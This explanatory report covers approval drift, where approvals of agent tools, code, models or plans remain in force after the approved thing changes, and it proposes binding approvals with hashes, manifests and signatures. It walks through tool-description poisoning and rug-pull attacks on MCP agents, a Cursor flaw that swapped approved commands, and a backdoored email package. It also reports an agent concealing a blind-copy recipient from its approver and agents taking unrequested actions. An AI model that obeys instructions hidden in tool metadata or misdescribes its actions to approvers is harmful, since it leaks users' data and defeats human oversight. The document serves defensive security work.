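# Keeping human approvals valid when the approved tool, code, model or plan changes

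## What an approval is and how the approved thing can change

An approval is a recorded decision, by a person or someone acting for them, that a particular thing may be used, merged, deployed or done. Suppose a bookkeeper adds a tool to an AI assistant so it can read invoices from a shared folder. The bookkeeper reads the tool's description, finds it reasonable and clicks "allow". A month later the tool's maker publishes an update that lets the tool email invoices as well as read them. The assistant loads the new version under the old name. Nobody asks the bookkeeper again, and the settings page still lists the tool as approved.

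The maker probably meant no harm, and customers may have asked for email. But the bookkeeper agreed to a tool that reads, and the assistant can now use it to send email. *Approval drift* occurs when people or software still treat an approval as valid although the artifact (the thing approved) differs from what the person approved. It also affects code changes, AI models and AI agents' plans.

### What people approve, and who does it

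An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act, for instance by reading files, running commands or sending messages. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) calls this program the runtime. The runtime shows the user a request for permission to run a command and executes it once the user agrees.

Agents reach outside services through tools. Most now do so through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that AI applications use to find and call tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this standard. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, gives editing a file, querying a database and booking a meeting as typical jobs, and notes that the code behind a server runs with the user's own credentials and file access. Each tool has a definition, which the model reads to learn what the tool is for and how to call it. Under the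 official MCP specification, a definition contains a name, usually a description in ordinary language, and a schema that lists the inputs the tool accepts. The user or a company administrator typically approves a server or its tools once, at installation. The specification recommends that a human also be able to refuse individual calls, and it allows the set of tools on a server to change over time.

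When programmers approve code, a colleague of the author usually reviews a pull request, which is a proposal to merge one or more commits into the main code. A commit is a recorded snapshot of every file in the project. Pull requests are designed to change during review. *About pull requests*, a help page from GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, lists updating a request "as it evolves" before it is merged as one of the ordinary uses.

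A model version is a particular trained model as its provider serves it. Most organisations don't hold the model but call it over the internet by name. Some names are snapshots, which stand for one fixed version. Others are aliases, which the provider can point at a new version. Providers don't always use these terms this way. OpenAI's *Changelog* calls chat-latest a "snapshot", although the company moves that name to its latest model. The approver of a model version is a manager, a risk committee or an outside auditor. In New York City, an independent bias audit of a hiring tool counts as regulatory evidence for up to a year. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, describes any such audit result as "a dated claim about a provider-controlled object".

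An agent's plan is the list of steps it proposes before starting work. The person who set the task approves the plan, or approves individual actions as the agent reaches them.

### From A to B

In all four cases, a person approves artifact A, A changes into B, and a person or program later uses B under the approval given to A.

| Artifact | Usual approver | A, at time 1 | B, at time 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
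| Tool definition | User or administrator | Reads invoices | Reads and emails invoices |
| Pull request | A fellow programmer | Three commits | The same three and a fourth |
| Model version | Manager, committee or auditor | The model behind a name in September | The model behind that name a year later |
| Plan | The person who set the task | Draft a reply and wait | Draft a reply and send it |

When an approval carries over to something that has changed, it is nearly always because the name or identifier stayed the same. A tool keeps its name, a pull request its number and a model its identifier, so a record that contains only that identifier fits the new version as well as the approved one. *Loop Engineering* (2026), a design for supervising coding agents, therefore treats an approval as a receipt that lists the approver, action, target, version and scope. A new commit voids the receipt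 even if the pull request looks the same. Approval of one version of a plan does not cover the next, and permission to run something in a test environment does not cover the live one. *Beyond Object Validation* (2026) adds the type of decision and the approver's role. For example, checking the formulas in a report does not count as agreeing to send it to a client.

*From Approval to Execution* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this structure for agent actions. The approved action A has a security meaning m(A), which includes the file or account it affects, the operation and the party on whose behalf it happens. The approval covers a set S of such meanings, and every action B that runs under it must satisfy m(B) ∈ S. An exact approval covers only m(A), while a broader one covers several meanings. In the paper's example, a user approves writing to a.txt. The program stores the pending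 action, later reads it back from a record that has changed in the meantime, and writes to b.txt. The approval still exists and names the right tool, but the meaning of the write to b.txt is outside S.

The formula also shows why a difference between A and B need not be a violation. If the maker of a tool corrects a spelling mistake in its description, B differs from A and the approval has drifted, but no sensible approver would have decided otherwise. A *material change* is one that could have altered the decision. Software can easily detect that two texts differ, but deciding whether the difference is material takes judgement, so it helps to treat these as separate questions.

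### Time of check to time of use

In computer security, the gap between time 1 and time 2 has an older name, *time of check to time of use* (TOCTOU). A program checks something and then acts on it, but the thing changes in between. The mail program in one version of Unix had this flaw in the early 1990s. It found an unused file name and created a temporary file under that name a moment later. An attacker who planted something under the name between those two steps could misdirect what the program wrote.

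The gap between a human approval and the use of what was approved can last for weeks. Hossen lists several ways it stays open: an automated job fetches the current state of a branch after the reviewer has acted, an agent runs an approved command later in a session, or a user leaves an "allow rule" in place so that matching commands run without a prompt. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, surveyed 39 papers and found a recurring defect, that "authorization is checked once and trusted forever". The survey groups races over files and web pages with changed MCP tools as cases of this defect, and notes that the researchers who study one problem do not cite those who study the other.

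Rashidi suggests that a remedy for one, validating again immediately before use, may also work for the other. A machine can easily repeat its check, but a person can't reread a tool definition at every call, and people who had to would soon stop reading. Software can instead compare B with a record of A each time. This works only if the record is precise enough to compare, for example because it includes a content hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data.

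### Failures that look like drift

Sometimes an approval leads to a bad result even though A and B are identical. Comparing B with the record won't reveal the problem, so a different remedy is needed.

A reviewer may be misled about what they are approving. *MCP Security Notification* (2025), by the security company Invariant Labs, reports an experiment with the coding tool Cursor in which a tool's description contained instructions to read private files and pass their contents along. The model received the full description, while the user saw a confirmation box with a simplified summary, and even the extended view hid the stolen data. The approval was flawed even though nothing changed afterward, because the user never got a fair look at what they were approving.

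An approval can also be too broad from the start. For example, someone who wants an agent to run the tests permits it to run any command, and the agent deletes a directory. In the notation above, S was too large and included the deletion. With allow rules, the distinction between drift and a broad approval depends on what the user meant to permit. In the two agent runtimes that Hossen studied, these rules match the text of a command and ignore the content of any file. A later edit to a permitted script is drift if the user had read the script and meant to permit it as written, but the approval was broad if the user meant to permit whatever the script might come to contain.

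Finally, the reviewer may judge badly. A programmer with full authority reads a complete and accurate copy of a code change, overlooks an error that lets anyone log in, and approves it. The team merges exactly that code. Better records would make the mistake easier to trace but wouldn't have prevented it.

### Who or what turns A into B

A hostile maker can deliberately change a tool after users approve it. Invariant Labs described the *rug pull*, in which a server replaces an approved tool description with a malicious one. It compared this to attacks on the Python Package Index, where a package can become harmful after people have come to rely on it.

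A compromised maker is honest, but someone else publishes in the maker's name. Kraishan cites studies of older package registries that document attackers taking over a maintainer's account and then issuing a malicious release. Even a careful check of the maker's reputation would not have protected an approver from this.

Tools and models often change through routine maintenance, without any attacker. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced the published versions of 515 MCP servers and found that by the latest version, their makers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. Change is slower in the public MCP registry, where *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) found that 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days, though an entry only lists a server and does not include its tool definitions. Model providers also update their models,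 sometimes under the same name, as OpenAI did with the GPT-5.5 Instant update it announced on May 28, 2026. A model update that the provider does not disclose with a version and a date is a *silent update*.

Facchini's audit illustrates how this can affect an approval over a year. In September 2025 Facchini had four models decide whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. A year later the providers had retired two of the models and withdrawn a third from the route the audit had used. The fourth was still available under the same identifier, but its bias toward founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its earlier size, so the audit's figure was no longer correct.

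The agent itself can also make the change by doing something other than what the person approved, which is called *plan deviation*. Rashidi reports on a benchmark of 500 scenarios that counted how often agents took harmless but unrequested actions. The coding agent Claude Code took none when the prompt stated what it was authorised to do, but the rate rose to 17.1% when the experimenters removed that statement. This is indirect evidence about plan deviation, because the benchmark concerned tasks rather than plans that someone had approved step by step. It does show that an agent can go beyond its assignment while staying within its technical permissions.

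An approver often cannot tell these causes apart. Kraishan found 370 MCP servers whose remote address had moved to a different host while their name in the public registry stayed the same. Either a company switching cloud providers or an attacker could make that change. The cause affects how urgently someone should respond, but the approver has to notice the change before anyone can ask what caused it.

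### When the artifact stays the same

An approval can also lose its basis while the artifact stays the same. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), a person approves paying an invoice, and the company then blocks the vendor. The invoice and the amount are unchanged, but the old approval should no longer release the money. This is not strictly approval drift, because A never became B, but the person has the same reason to want to be asked again.

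In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) measured the effect in five simulated self-adjusting systems, including a sensor network and a job dispatcher. An automatic checker stood in for the human approver, and there was no attacker. Depending on the system, 3.4% to 24.7% of actions that were acceptable when checked had become unacceptable eight simulator steps later. These rates are weak evidence of how fast a human approval expires, because the approver was automatic and a step represents a different amount of time in each system. They do show that ordinary change in the surroundings can make an approved action unacceptable.

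The boundary between an artifact and its surroundings is partly a matter of choice. Hossen describes an approved deployment file that contains little more than a single command. What the command creates, including who gets access to what, depends on other files that it loads. In the history of 20 public software projects, 542 commits changed a file that the approved operation reads, and 296 of them left the approved file untouched. All of these commits were ordinary development. Hossen chose projects whose approved files lead to other files, so the share would be lower in a random sample. The 296 commits changed what was approved only if the reviewer approved the deployment rather than the one file, and in that case the record doesn't show the changes.

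Real cases can combine several of these problems. Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for a vendor of runtime controls, construct an example in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*. Software finds three departures from the underwriting guidelines in an insurance application, and an agent condenses them into "one material issue". A junior underwriter approves the application based on that summary, without the seniority required for a property of this value. A senior colleague with the required authority then reviews all three departures, corrects the summary and gives an approval that is valid at the time. Before the insurer issues the policy, an inspector reports a fourth departure. A check that only compares the text of the policy with the approved text would still let the policy through.

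## Recording exactly what was approved

When the bookkeeper clicks "allow", the assistant has to store a record that it can compare with the tool later. *Binding* an approval means tying it to something checkable, so that the approval stops being valid when that thing changes. The choice of what to record determines which later changes anyone can detect.

### Five ways to bind an approval

The table lists bindings from weakest to strongest. It shows what a record might contain for the invoice tool and, in the last two rows, for a payment the assistant proposes.

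| Binding | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| Name | "invoices" |
| Version label | "invoices", version 1.4.0 |
| Exact content | A hash of the tool's whole definition |
| Effect | Pay €480 from the office account to one particular vendor account |
| Conditions | The same payment, provided the vendor is not blocked and the invoice is still unpaid |

An approval recorded only by name still applies after the thing it names has changed. Until a fix in 2025, the coding tool Cursor could therefore run an altered command under an old approval. Two tools can also share a name. *MCPGuard* (2025), a study of vulnerabilities in MCP servers, describes a malicious server that registers a tool under a legitimate tool's name. An application that looks up tools by name alone may then call the wrong one.

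A version label reveals a change to a tool only if the publisher updates the number. *MCPGuard* found that MCP implementations did not require versions to be signed or changes to be audited, so users had little chance of spotting an edit made under the old number.

Recording the exact content that was approved makes it possible to detect any edit to the text, even a corrected comma, but not changes in what the text refers to. Suppose someone approves a command that writes to report.txt, which is a symbolic link, a small file that redirects to another. Anyone who repoints the link changes where the data goes without changing the command. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a report of approvals in which a link led somewhere other than the approval dialog had shown.

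To bind an approval to an effect, software first works out what every name in the action refers to, then records the result. Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway, a separate program out of the agent's reach, that turns each tool call into a description of its effect. The description covers the tool, the arguments and the context, such as the session and the person the agent acts for, but leaves out the agent's own explanation of what it is doing. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) uses a simpler method, in which the system saves the complete call when it asks for approval, including the records that the parameters refer to, and runs the saved copy after approval. That protects the approval only if nobody can edit the saved copy, since the stored record is what changed in the earlier example of a.txt and b.txt.

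An agent can also achieve the same effect through an action that doesn't require approval. In a scenario from *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a company requires approval before an agent emails outsiders. The agent instead adds an outsider to a meeting, and information leaves the company without anyone's approval. The proposed remedy is to require approval for the capability to send information externally, so that both actions trigger it. This depends on how well the list of actions and their capabilities is made, since someone must first notice that a calendar tool can send messages.

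A record of the exact effect doesn't capture changes in the surroundings, such as the blocked vendor, so it can include conditions too. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, gives the example of an agent that prepares to open a make-up quiz for one student. The record holds the course, the quiz, the student, the opening and closing times and a hash of the questions. It also holds the preconditions that the student has made no attempts and the quiz is unpublished. The approval lapses after 15 minutes. Just before publishing, the program checks the conditions again, and if any has changed, it stops and prepares a new request. *Beyond Approved Actions* describes a stricter rule that also voids an approval when the software component that carries out the action has changed.

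Conditions miss anything nobody thought to list, but each added condition gives a sound approval another way to lapse. In the slides' exercise, each pair of students compares its record with another pair's, finds one field that only the other pair tied its approval to, and decides whether the extra friction makes the approval any safer.

Binding an approval to effects and conditions suits single actions. A tool approved for months of varied use has no single effect to record, so binding the approval to the tool's exact content is usually the strongest option. The same is true of code and model files.

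### A worked example

Suppose the invoice tool has this definition, with three fields:

```
{
  "name": "invoices",
  "description": "Reads invoices from the shared folder.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {"folder": {"type": "string"}}
  }
}
```

The format is JSON, a common text format for structured data, which allows many spellings of the same data. A program may add or drop spaces, reorder the fields, or write 4.5 as 4.50. A hash function works on bytes, so each spelling would produce a different hash. The software must therefore convert the data to one agreed spelling, called a canonical form, before hashing it.

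Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, define such a form. A program removes the whitespace between elements, writes text and numbers in one fixed way, sorts the fields by name at every level of nesting, and encodes the result as UTF-8, the usual way to store text as bytes. The invoice tool becomes a single line of 148 bytes:

```
{"description":"Reads invoices from the shared folder.","inputSchema":{"properties":{"folder":{"type":"string"}},"type":"object"},"name":"invoices"}
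```

The program then applies SHA-256, a standard hash function that turns input of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The approval record stores the result, H1. Before each use, the software repeats these steps on the definition the server now offers.

A month later the maker changes one word:

```
{"description":"Sends invoices from the shared folder.","inputSchema":{"properties":{"folder":{"type":"string"}},"type":"object"},"name":"invoices"}
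```

"Reads" and "Sends" have the same length and differ in two letters, so 146 of the 148 bytes are unchanged. But the new hash, H2, has no visible resemblance to H1. Because the two hashes differ, the software withholds the tool. Anyone can repeat the comparison by saving each line to a file, without a final line break, and running a program such as sha256sum on both files.

Nobody can tell from H1 and H2 alone whether the maker changed one letter or rewrote the tool. The record should therefore keep the full approved text beside the hash, so the software can show the bookkeeper that "Reads" has become "Sends".

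Now suppose that the maker changes nothing, but a new software library on the server sends the fields in another order:

```
{"name":"invoices","description":"Reads invoices from the shared folder.","inputSchema":{"type":"object","properties":{"folder":{"type":"string"}}}}
```

If the software hashed this text as it arrived, the hash would differ from H1 and the bookkeeper would get a request to approve a tool that had not changed. With canonical form, the software first sorts the fields back into the approved order and gets H1 again.

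Some false alarms remain. Rundgren and colleagues preserve the order of items in a list, so a server that shuffles its list of required inputs at every start will trigger an alarm each time. They also leave characters unchanged. Unicode, the standard catalogue of characters, can represent "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent, and these look identical on screen but hash differently.

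Canonical form can also hide a change. The standard stores numbers with limited precision, so the integers 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 both come out as the first. If these were account numbers, someone could swap one for the other without altering the hash, and a payment program that reads integers exactly would pay a different account. Rundgren and colleagues recommend avoiding this problem by writing such long numbers as text.

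A more ordinary mistake is to hash only some of the fields. If the software hashes only the name, description and schema, and the maker later adds a fourth field that the model reads, the hash will still match. Hashing the whole definition as the model receives it is safer.

### Manifests

The definition is only a small part of the tool, which also includes a program, the libraries it loads and perhaps some configuration files. A *manifest* lists these components with a hash for each. The software puts the manifest into canonical form and hashes that too. Changing one line in one library changes the library's hash, which changes the manifest and its hash. One short value in the approval record can therefore cover thousands of files, and a line-by-line comparison of the old and new manifests shows which file changed. The quiz example works this way on a small scale. The approved record contains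 the hash of the questions, so replacing a question changes the record's hash.

A manifest covers only what it lists. One that listed only Hossen's approved deployment files would have missed every change to the other files they load. An entry can also identify a component too loosely. Listing a library as "version 2 or later" ties the approval only to a name and a range of version labels, so the library's maker can put new code into the approved tool at any time.

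### What a signature adds

A matching hash shows that the artifact is the one someone approved, but not who made it. Publishers use digital signatures to show who made it. A publisher uses a private key to compute a signature over the content, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature was made with that private key for that content.

*ETDI* (2025) proposes that the provider of an MCP tool sign the tool's entire definition, including a version number and a list of the permissions it needs. The user's application must verify the signature before it shows the tool to the user or the model. This closes the gap that *MCPGuard* describes, because a stranger who copies the tool's name can't produce a valid signature without stealing the provider's key.

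A signature identifies who published a version but doesn't show that anyone reviewed it. Suppose the invoice tool's maker sells the business, and the new owner adds a line that copies every invoice to their own server. If they sign the update with the same key, the signature still verifies. The same happens if a thief obtains the key. *ETDI* guards against this with a separate rule that requires the user's approval again for any new version of a definition. An application that accepted every update with a valid signature would be approving the publisher, which is a much broader decision than approving a tool.

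Some publishers of AI models now sign their files in a similar way. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool hashes every file in a model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest, so one check covers both the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the configuration files. Nvidia began signing models in its own catalogue the same year. Signing is voluntary, and many downloadable models have no signature. An organisation that downloads an unsigned model can still hash the files when it approves them, and use those hashes to detect any later change to its copy. Neither check shows how the model behaves or whether anyone tested it.

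Approvers can sign too. In the design by Kodathala and colleagues, the gateway computes a SHA-256 hash of the action's effect in the RFC 8785 form, and the user's phone signs the hash with a passkey, a private key stored on the phone. An auditor who has the public key can later confirm that this exact action was approved on the user's phone, without trusting the agent's logs. Such records are rare so far. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten programs for running agents and found none that produced an approval record an outsider could verify.

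### What the approver saw

A signature from the approver's phone proves that the device signed a particular hash. People can't read hashes, so they rely on the description on the screen, which the passkey neither produces nor checks. If that description is wrong, the record will contain a valid signature for an action the approver never saw. Security engineers call the requirement that the display match what is signed *what you see is what you sign*.

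Kodathala and colleagues illustrate the problem with an email. A user asks an agent to send a report to their boss. The agent, which an attacker controls, adds a blind copy to an outside address and omits it from an otherwise accurate description of the action. In the experiment, 15 language models acted as approvers. All of them approved the request when they read the agent's description, but refused it when they read a card that named both recipients, which the gateway had generated from the actual call.

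Across all test cases with these models, the card raised the share of attacks caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test materials. No people took part in the study, so it can't show how often a tired employee would notice the extra recipient. It does show that the agent's description left out information an approver needed, so a person reading it would have lacked that information too.

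An approval record should therefore cover the display as well as the artifact. The simplest way is to save the exact text or image the approver saw. The alternative is to record which program and version produced the display, so that someone can generate it again. That program should build the display from the artifact itself and put anything the agent wrote in a box marked as unverified. It should also never show two different actions identically. If a screen cuts off descriptions after 200 characters, two tools whose descriptions differ only after that point look the same, and a hash of the full text covers words the approver could not read.

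### The European payment rule

Banks in the European Union already have to meet a requirement of this kind. When a customer confirms an online payment, the process generates an authentication code, which the bank checks before it releases the money. Article 5 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires what it calls dynamic linking. The payment provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The code must be specific to both, and changing either invalidates it. The provider must also protect the information on the payer's screen against tampering throughout the process.

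The European Banking Authority (EBA) has confirmed that the regulation does not prescribe a technical solution and that the code need not be computed on the payer's device. A bank could use a hash, a signature or another method.

The rule is less exact for groups of payments. If a customer approves a batch, the code must be specific to the total and the listed payees, so under that wording a change in how the total is divided among those payees would not void the code. For a series of equal payments to the same payee, the customer must authenticate when setting up or amending the series and when making the first payment, but the bank may let the later payments through without further authentication. In the notation of the previous section, the customer approves a set S of payments, and a change to the definition of S requires a new approval.

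Kodathala and colleagues take the rule as the model for approving agents' actions, but payments are an easy case because the legislators could name in advance the two fields that matter most. An email has recipients, blind copies, attachments and text, and changing any of them might alter the sender's decision, so an approval record for agents has to cover every argument.

Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, reports that the Council of the EU adopted its position on the texts of new payment legislation on 29 October 2026, by 27 votes to none. Parliament still had to vote, and none of the texts had become law by 2 November.

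### What outsiders cannot hash

All of these methods need access to the thing being recorded, and approvers often don't have it. Many MCP tools run on their maker's server, so the user's application receives the definition and the results but never the code. *MCP-38* (2026), a taxonomy of threats to MCP systems, lists several changes that can happen without the user seeing them: the maker adds a backdoor while keeping the same interface, one of the server's dependencies becomes malicious, or requests start going to an attacker's machine. H1 still matches after any of these changes if the definition stays the same.

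*ETDI* partly addresses this by allowing the signed definition to include a hash of the server's API contract, a formal description of the requests the server accepts and the replies it gives. If the maker adds a new kind of request, the hash changes and the user has to approve again. But the hash would not change if the maker added a backdoor that copies each invoice and then returns the usual reply, because that still fits the old contract. The maker also supplies the hash, so a dishonest maker could leave it unchanged even when the contract changes. To bind an approval to the code itself, the user needs to run a copy of the server on a machine they control, which may be impossible for tools that depend on the maker's data.

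Customers of a hosted model have no file to hash, because the weights stay with the provider. They can record the model's identifier, the settings and the date, but this ties the approval only to a name or, at best, a version label. Even if the host names its models by content hash, customers have to trust that it is running the files the name refers to. They can also record a set of test questions and the answers the model gave on the day they approved it.

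## Keeping the approval of an agent's tools valid

An approval record protects users only if a program checks it against the tool that the server now offers. MCP doesn't require this check, and in 2025 researchers found that popular applications didn't do it.

### How a description reaches the model

The MCP specification calls the AI application the host, and the component inside it that talks to servers the client. Security researchers usually call the whole application the client. It handles tools in six steps:

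1. The user adds a server to the configuration, either as a command that starts a program on their own machine or as a network address.
2. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with a definition of each tool.
3. The client asks the user for consent, in a dialog that shows the tools' names and sometimes their descriptions.
4. The client copies the definitions into the model's context, the text that the model receives together with the user's request.
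5. The model chooses a tool and fills in its inputs. The client may ask the user to confirm. It then sends the server a `tools/call` request, and the server runs its code.
6. At the next start, or when its copy of the list expires, the client requests the list again and copies whatever it receives into the context.

Step 6 does not lead back to step 3. A new definition replaces the approved one unless the client's developers have added a comparison of the two.

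Editing a tool's description can change what an agent does even when the tool's code stays the same. A language model reads the description as part of its input, and no firm boundary separates text that informs the model from text that instructs it. For example, an honest maker of the invoice tool could easily add "For better answers, fetch the last five years" to the description. An assistant that used to open one invoice may then open hundreds.

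A description can also change how the model uses other tools. In its first post on these attacks, on 1 April 2025, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted email server and to a server of its own, which offered a tool for adding numbers. The adding tool's description contained instructions about email, and the agent followed them, sending messages to the attacker even when the user had named someone else. This kind of attack works even if the adding tool never runs, so the log may show only the trusted email tool. An approver therefore can't judge a changed description only by what that tool does.

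### A description that changed at the second launch

Six days later, Invariant Labs combined this technique with a rug pull in *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025). The agent had access to a genuine server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages and to the researchers' own server, which offered a random fact of the day. At the first launch, the researchers' server sent a harmless description, which the user approved. From the second launch on, the same program sent a description with instructions for the model to address messages in the WhatsApp tool to the attacker's number and include the user's message history. The client loaded the new description without prompting the user for approval again.

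The user still had to confirm each outgoing message, but the confirmation box showed a bare phone number and what looked like a short greeting, while the stolen history was off screen to the right. Restricting what the attacker's server could do on the machine wouldn't have helped, because the attack relied only on the model following the description. Invariant Labs, which sells protection against such attacks, staged this one itself, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how often it happens.

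### A command that changed under an approved name

Cursor also had a weakness at step 1. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) describe it in *CVE-2025-54136*, which is also its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A shared project can include a file that lists each MCP server's name, command and command arguments. Cursor asked the user to approve each entry the first time it appeared, then stored the approval under the entry's name alone.

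An attacker with write access to the project could therefore add an entry with a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it and then replace the command. Cursor ran the replacement every time the colleague opened the project. Researchers at the security company Check Point used this to gain lasting remote access to a test victim's machine. They didn't have to deceive a language model, because Cursor itself ran the command.

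The researchers reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a new version on 29 July. The release notes did not mention the flaw, but in the researchers' tests any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggered a new prompt. This produces some needless prompts, which matter little in a file that people seldom edit. The approval still doesn't cover what the entry's text refers to. If an entry tells Cursor to run the latest version of a package, the package can change without triggering a new prompt, because the entry stays the same.

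### A line of code that no description mentioned

The makers of Postmark, a service for sending email, publish an MCP server on GitHub. In September 2025 a developer with no connection to Postmark copied that code and published it as postmark-mcp on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. The security company Koi, which discovered the attack, reports that the versions before 1.0.16 worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious software, also lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version.

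By Koi's account, nothing else changed in that release. The tool kept its name, description and inputs, so a hash of its definition would still have matched. Confirming each email wouldn't have helped either, because the server added the extra recipient after receiving the agent's call. In the experiment by Kodathala and colleagues, a card generated from the actual call showed the blind copy because the agent had added it to the call itself. To find the copy here, someone had to compare the package's code with the previous version or examine the emails that were actually sent.

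Accounts differ on how long the harmless versions had been available and how widely people used the package. Koi says the tool had become part of developers' daily work, with 1,500 downloads a week, and that emails had been leaking "for months". The news site The Hacker News reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released version 1.0.16 on 17 September, and that the package had 1,643 downloads in total. OSV's record, published on 26 September, confirms the version number but gives no release dates or download counts.

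If the reported dates are right, the harmless versions were current for about two days, and the public record appeared nine days after the malicious release. Both download figures can be true if nearly all the downloads fell within one week, but then 1,500 was that week's count rather than a steady rate. Koi's estimate of 300 affected organisations assumes that a fifth of the weekly downloads were in active use, which Koi calls a guess.

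Anyone who installed the package in the first two days and then updated had approved a harmless version that later changed. Many others probably never had a harmless version, so their approval was misinformed from the start. PolicyLayer's *MCP rug pull*, a vendor's reference page, reports finding no confirmed rug pull with named victims in production as of April 2026.

The table compares three checks against the three cases.

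| Case | What changed | Comparing the configuration | Comparing the definition | Fixing the package version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp demonstration | The description | Misses it | Catches it | Misses it, because one program sends both descriptions |
| Cursor flaw | The command that starts the server | Catches it | Comes too late, because the command has already run | Misses it, because the attacker replaces the whole command |
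| postmark-mcp | One line of code | Misses it | Misses it | Keeps the old code in use |

### What the protocol provides

A server can declare that it sends a `tools/list_changed` notification when its list of tools changes, and the client can then fetch the list again. Since the July 2026 revision, clients receive these notifications only if they open a stream and ask for them. The notification doesn't describe the change, and it is voluntary, so the maker of a malicious server can leave it out.

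The July revision added a second signal. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) requires servers to attach a lifetime in milliseconds, `ttlMs`, to each complete tool list. If the client receives the list at time t_received, the list counts as fresh while

now < t_received + ttlMs.

If `ttlMs` is 300,000, the client can reuse the tool list for five minutes. After that, it should fetch the list again the next time it needs it. The lifetime is only a hint, and the server may change its tools sooner. A change notification makes the client's copy stale immediately.

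*SEP-2549* (McCaffrey, 2026) proposed these fields to spare clients needless requests and long-lived connections. Its security discussion considers a server that sets too long a lifetime, so that clients keep old data. For an approval, refreshing the list is riskier than keeping an old one, because a client with an old list at least gives the model the text that the user approved.

Neither signal creates a duty to ask for consent again. None of the nine major and twelve minor changes in the Model Context Protocol project's July 2026 changelog concerns renewed consent for a changed tool. The project did write a similar rule for login credentials. A client must not reuse credentials with an authorization server other than the one that issued them, and must register again if that server changes.

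Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), in its November 2025 revision, states the broader principle that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". This "must" is in lower case, and the document gives such words formal force only when they are in capitals. According to the document, the protocol also can't enforce its consent principles. Even asking before every call would not have stopped the WhatsApp attack, because the malicious tool never had to run and the user did confirm the message.

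*Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, 2026) reports a July 2026 test of the protocol (MCP). A server offered a harmless file-listing tool at the first request and a poisoned definition under the same name at the second. Nothing in the protocol forced the client to ask for consent again. The result was the same with three Python libraries for building servers, but this adds little evidence because consent is handled by the client, and the test used only one client, written by the researcher. The test therefore shows that MCP permits such a change without new consent, but it does not show how Cursor or ChatGPT behaves.

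SEP-1766, a proposed change to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), would have servers publish a SHA-256 hash for every tool. It was still open on 1 May 2026, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design document by the makers of an MCP gateway. The July changelog doesn't include it, and the draft text on tools for the protocol's next revision adds no requirement to seek consent again. Clients can already hash the definitions they receive, so they don't have to wait for such a rule.

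### What current clients do

Because the protocol leaves the decision to clients, an approver needs to know how their client behaves. The strictest documented arrangement is OpenAI's, which applies to apps that a company adds to its own ChatGPT workspace. In *MCP App updates / notification*, Shay-NoodleSeed asked on OpenAI's forum for better update notices, and a reply citing OpenAI's documentation explained that ChatGPT uses a "frozen" snapshot of the approved app's tools. A new definition takes effect only after an administrator refreshes the app and publishes it again. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, only administrators and owners can publish apps.

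This arrangement keeps unapproved descriptions away from the model, but ChatGPT doesn't alert administrators when an app needs review or prompt users to update. If the maker's changes to a tool are incompatible with the snapshot, users can get errors until an administrator publishes the update. The snapshot also doesn't prevent changes to the server, so the maker's new code handles calls as soon as it goes live.

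OpenAI has made conflicting statements about how it reviews changes to plugins in ChatGPT's public directory. The developer jbrodriguez reported in *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin* that ChatGPT kept using an old description after a small change. According to the forum reply, ChatGPT stores a reviewed snapshot, and any change to a description, name, schema or tool list needs a new version and another review. But OpenAI's developer pages describe a process that picks up server changes automatically and publishes eligible ones after automated checks. The two statements may describe the process at different times. Under either process, the user who installed the plugin does not decide on the change and relies on OpenAI's review or automated checks.

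According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code asks the user to approve servers that come with a project and shows each one as "Pending approval" until the user does. Claude Code also supports change notifications, so servers can update their tools without the user reconnecting. It is unclear from these two passages whether Claude Code asks again when an approved server changes a description.

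Users have also reported that clients don't always act on the notifications. A bug report on Cursor's forum, *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*, describes a test server that added a second tool and sent the notification. The tool stayed unavailable until the session restarted, and the reporter saw the same behaviour in Claude Code. A client that ignores notifications keeps the old definitions during a session and loads the new ones at the next start, which is when Invariant Labs' server made its switch.

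Cursor's July 2025 fix covers changes to a server's configuration entry. Charikov and colleagues reported testing changed entries, but not changed tool definitions from a server whose entry stayed the same. An administrator can test whether any client detects changed definitions by using a harmless server that changes one word of a tool description between two launches. If no prompt appears, the client's approval doesn't depend on the description.

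### Pinning definitions

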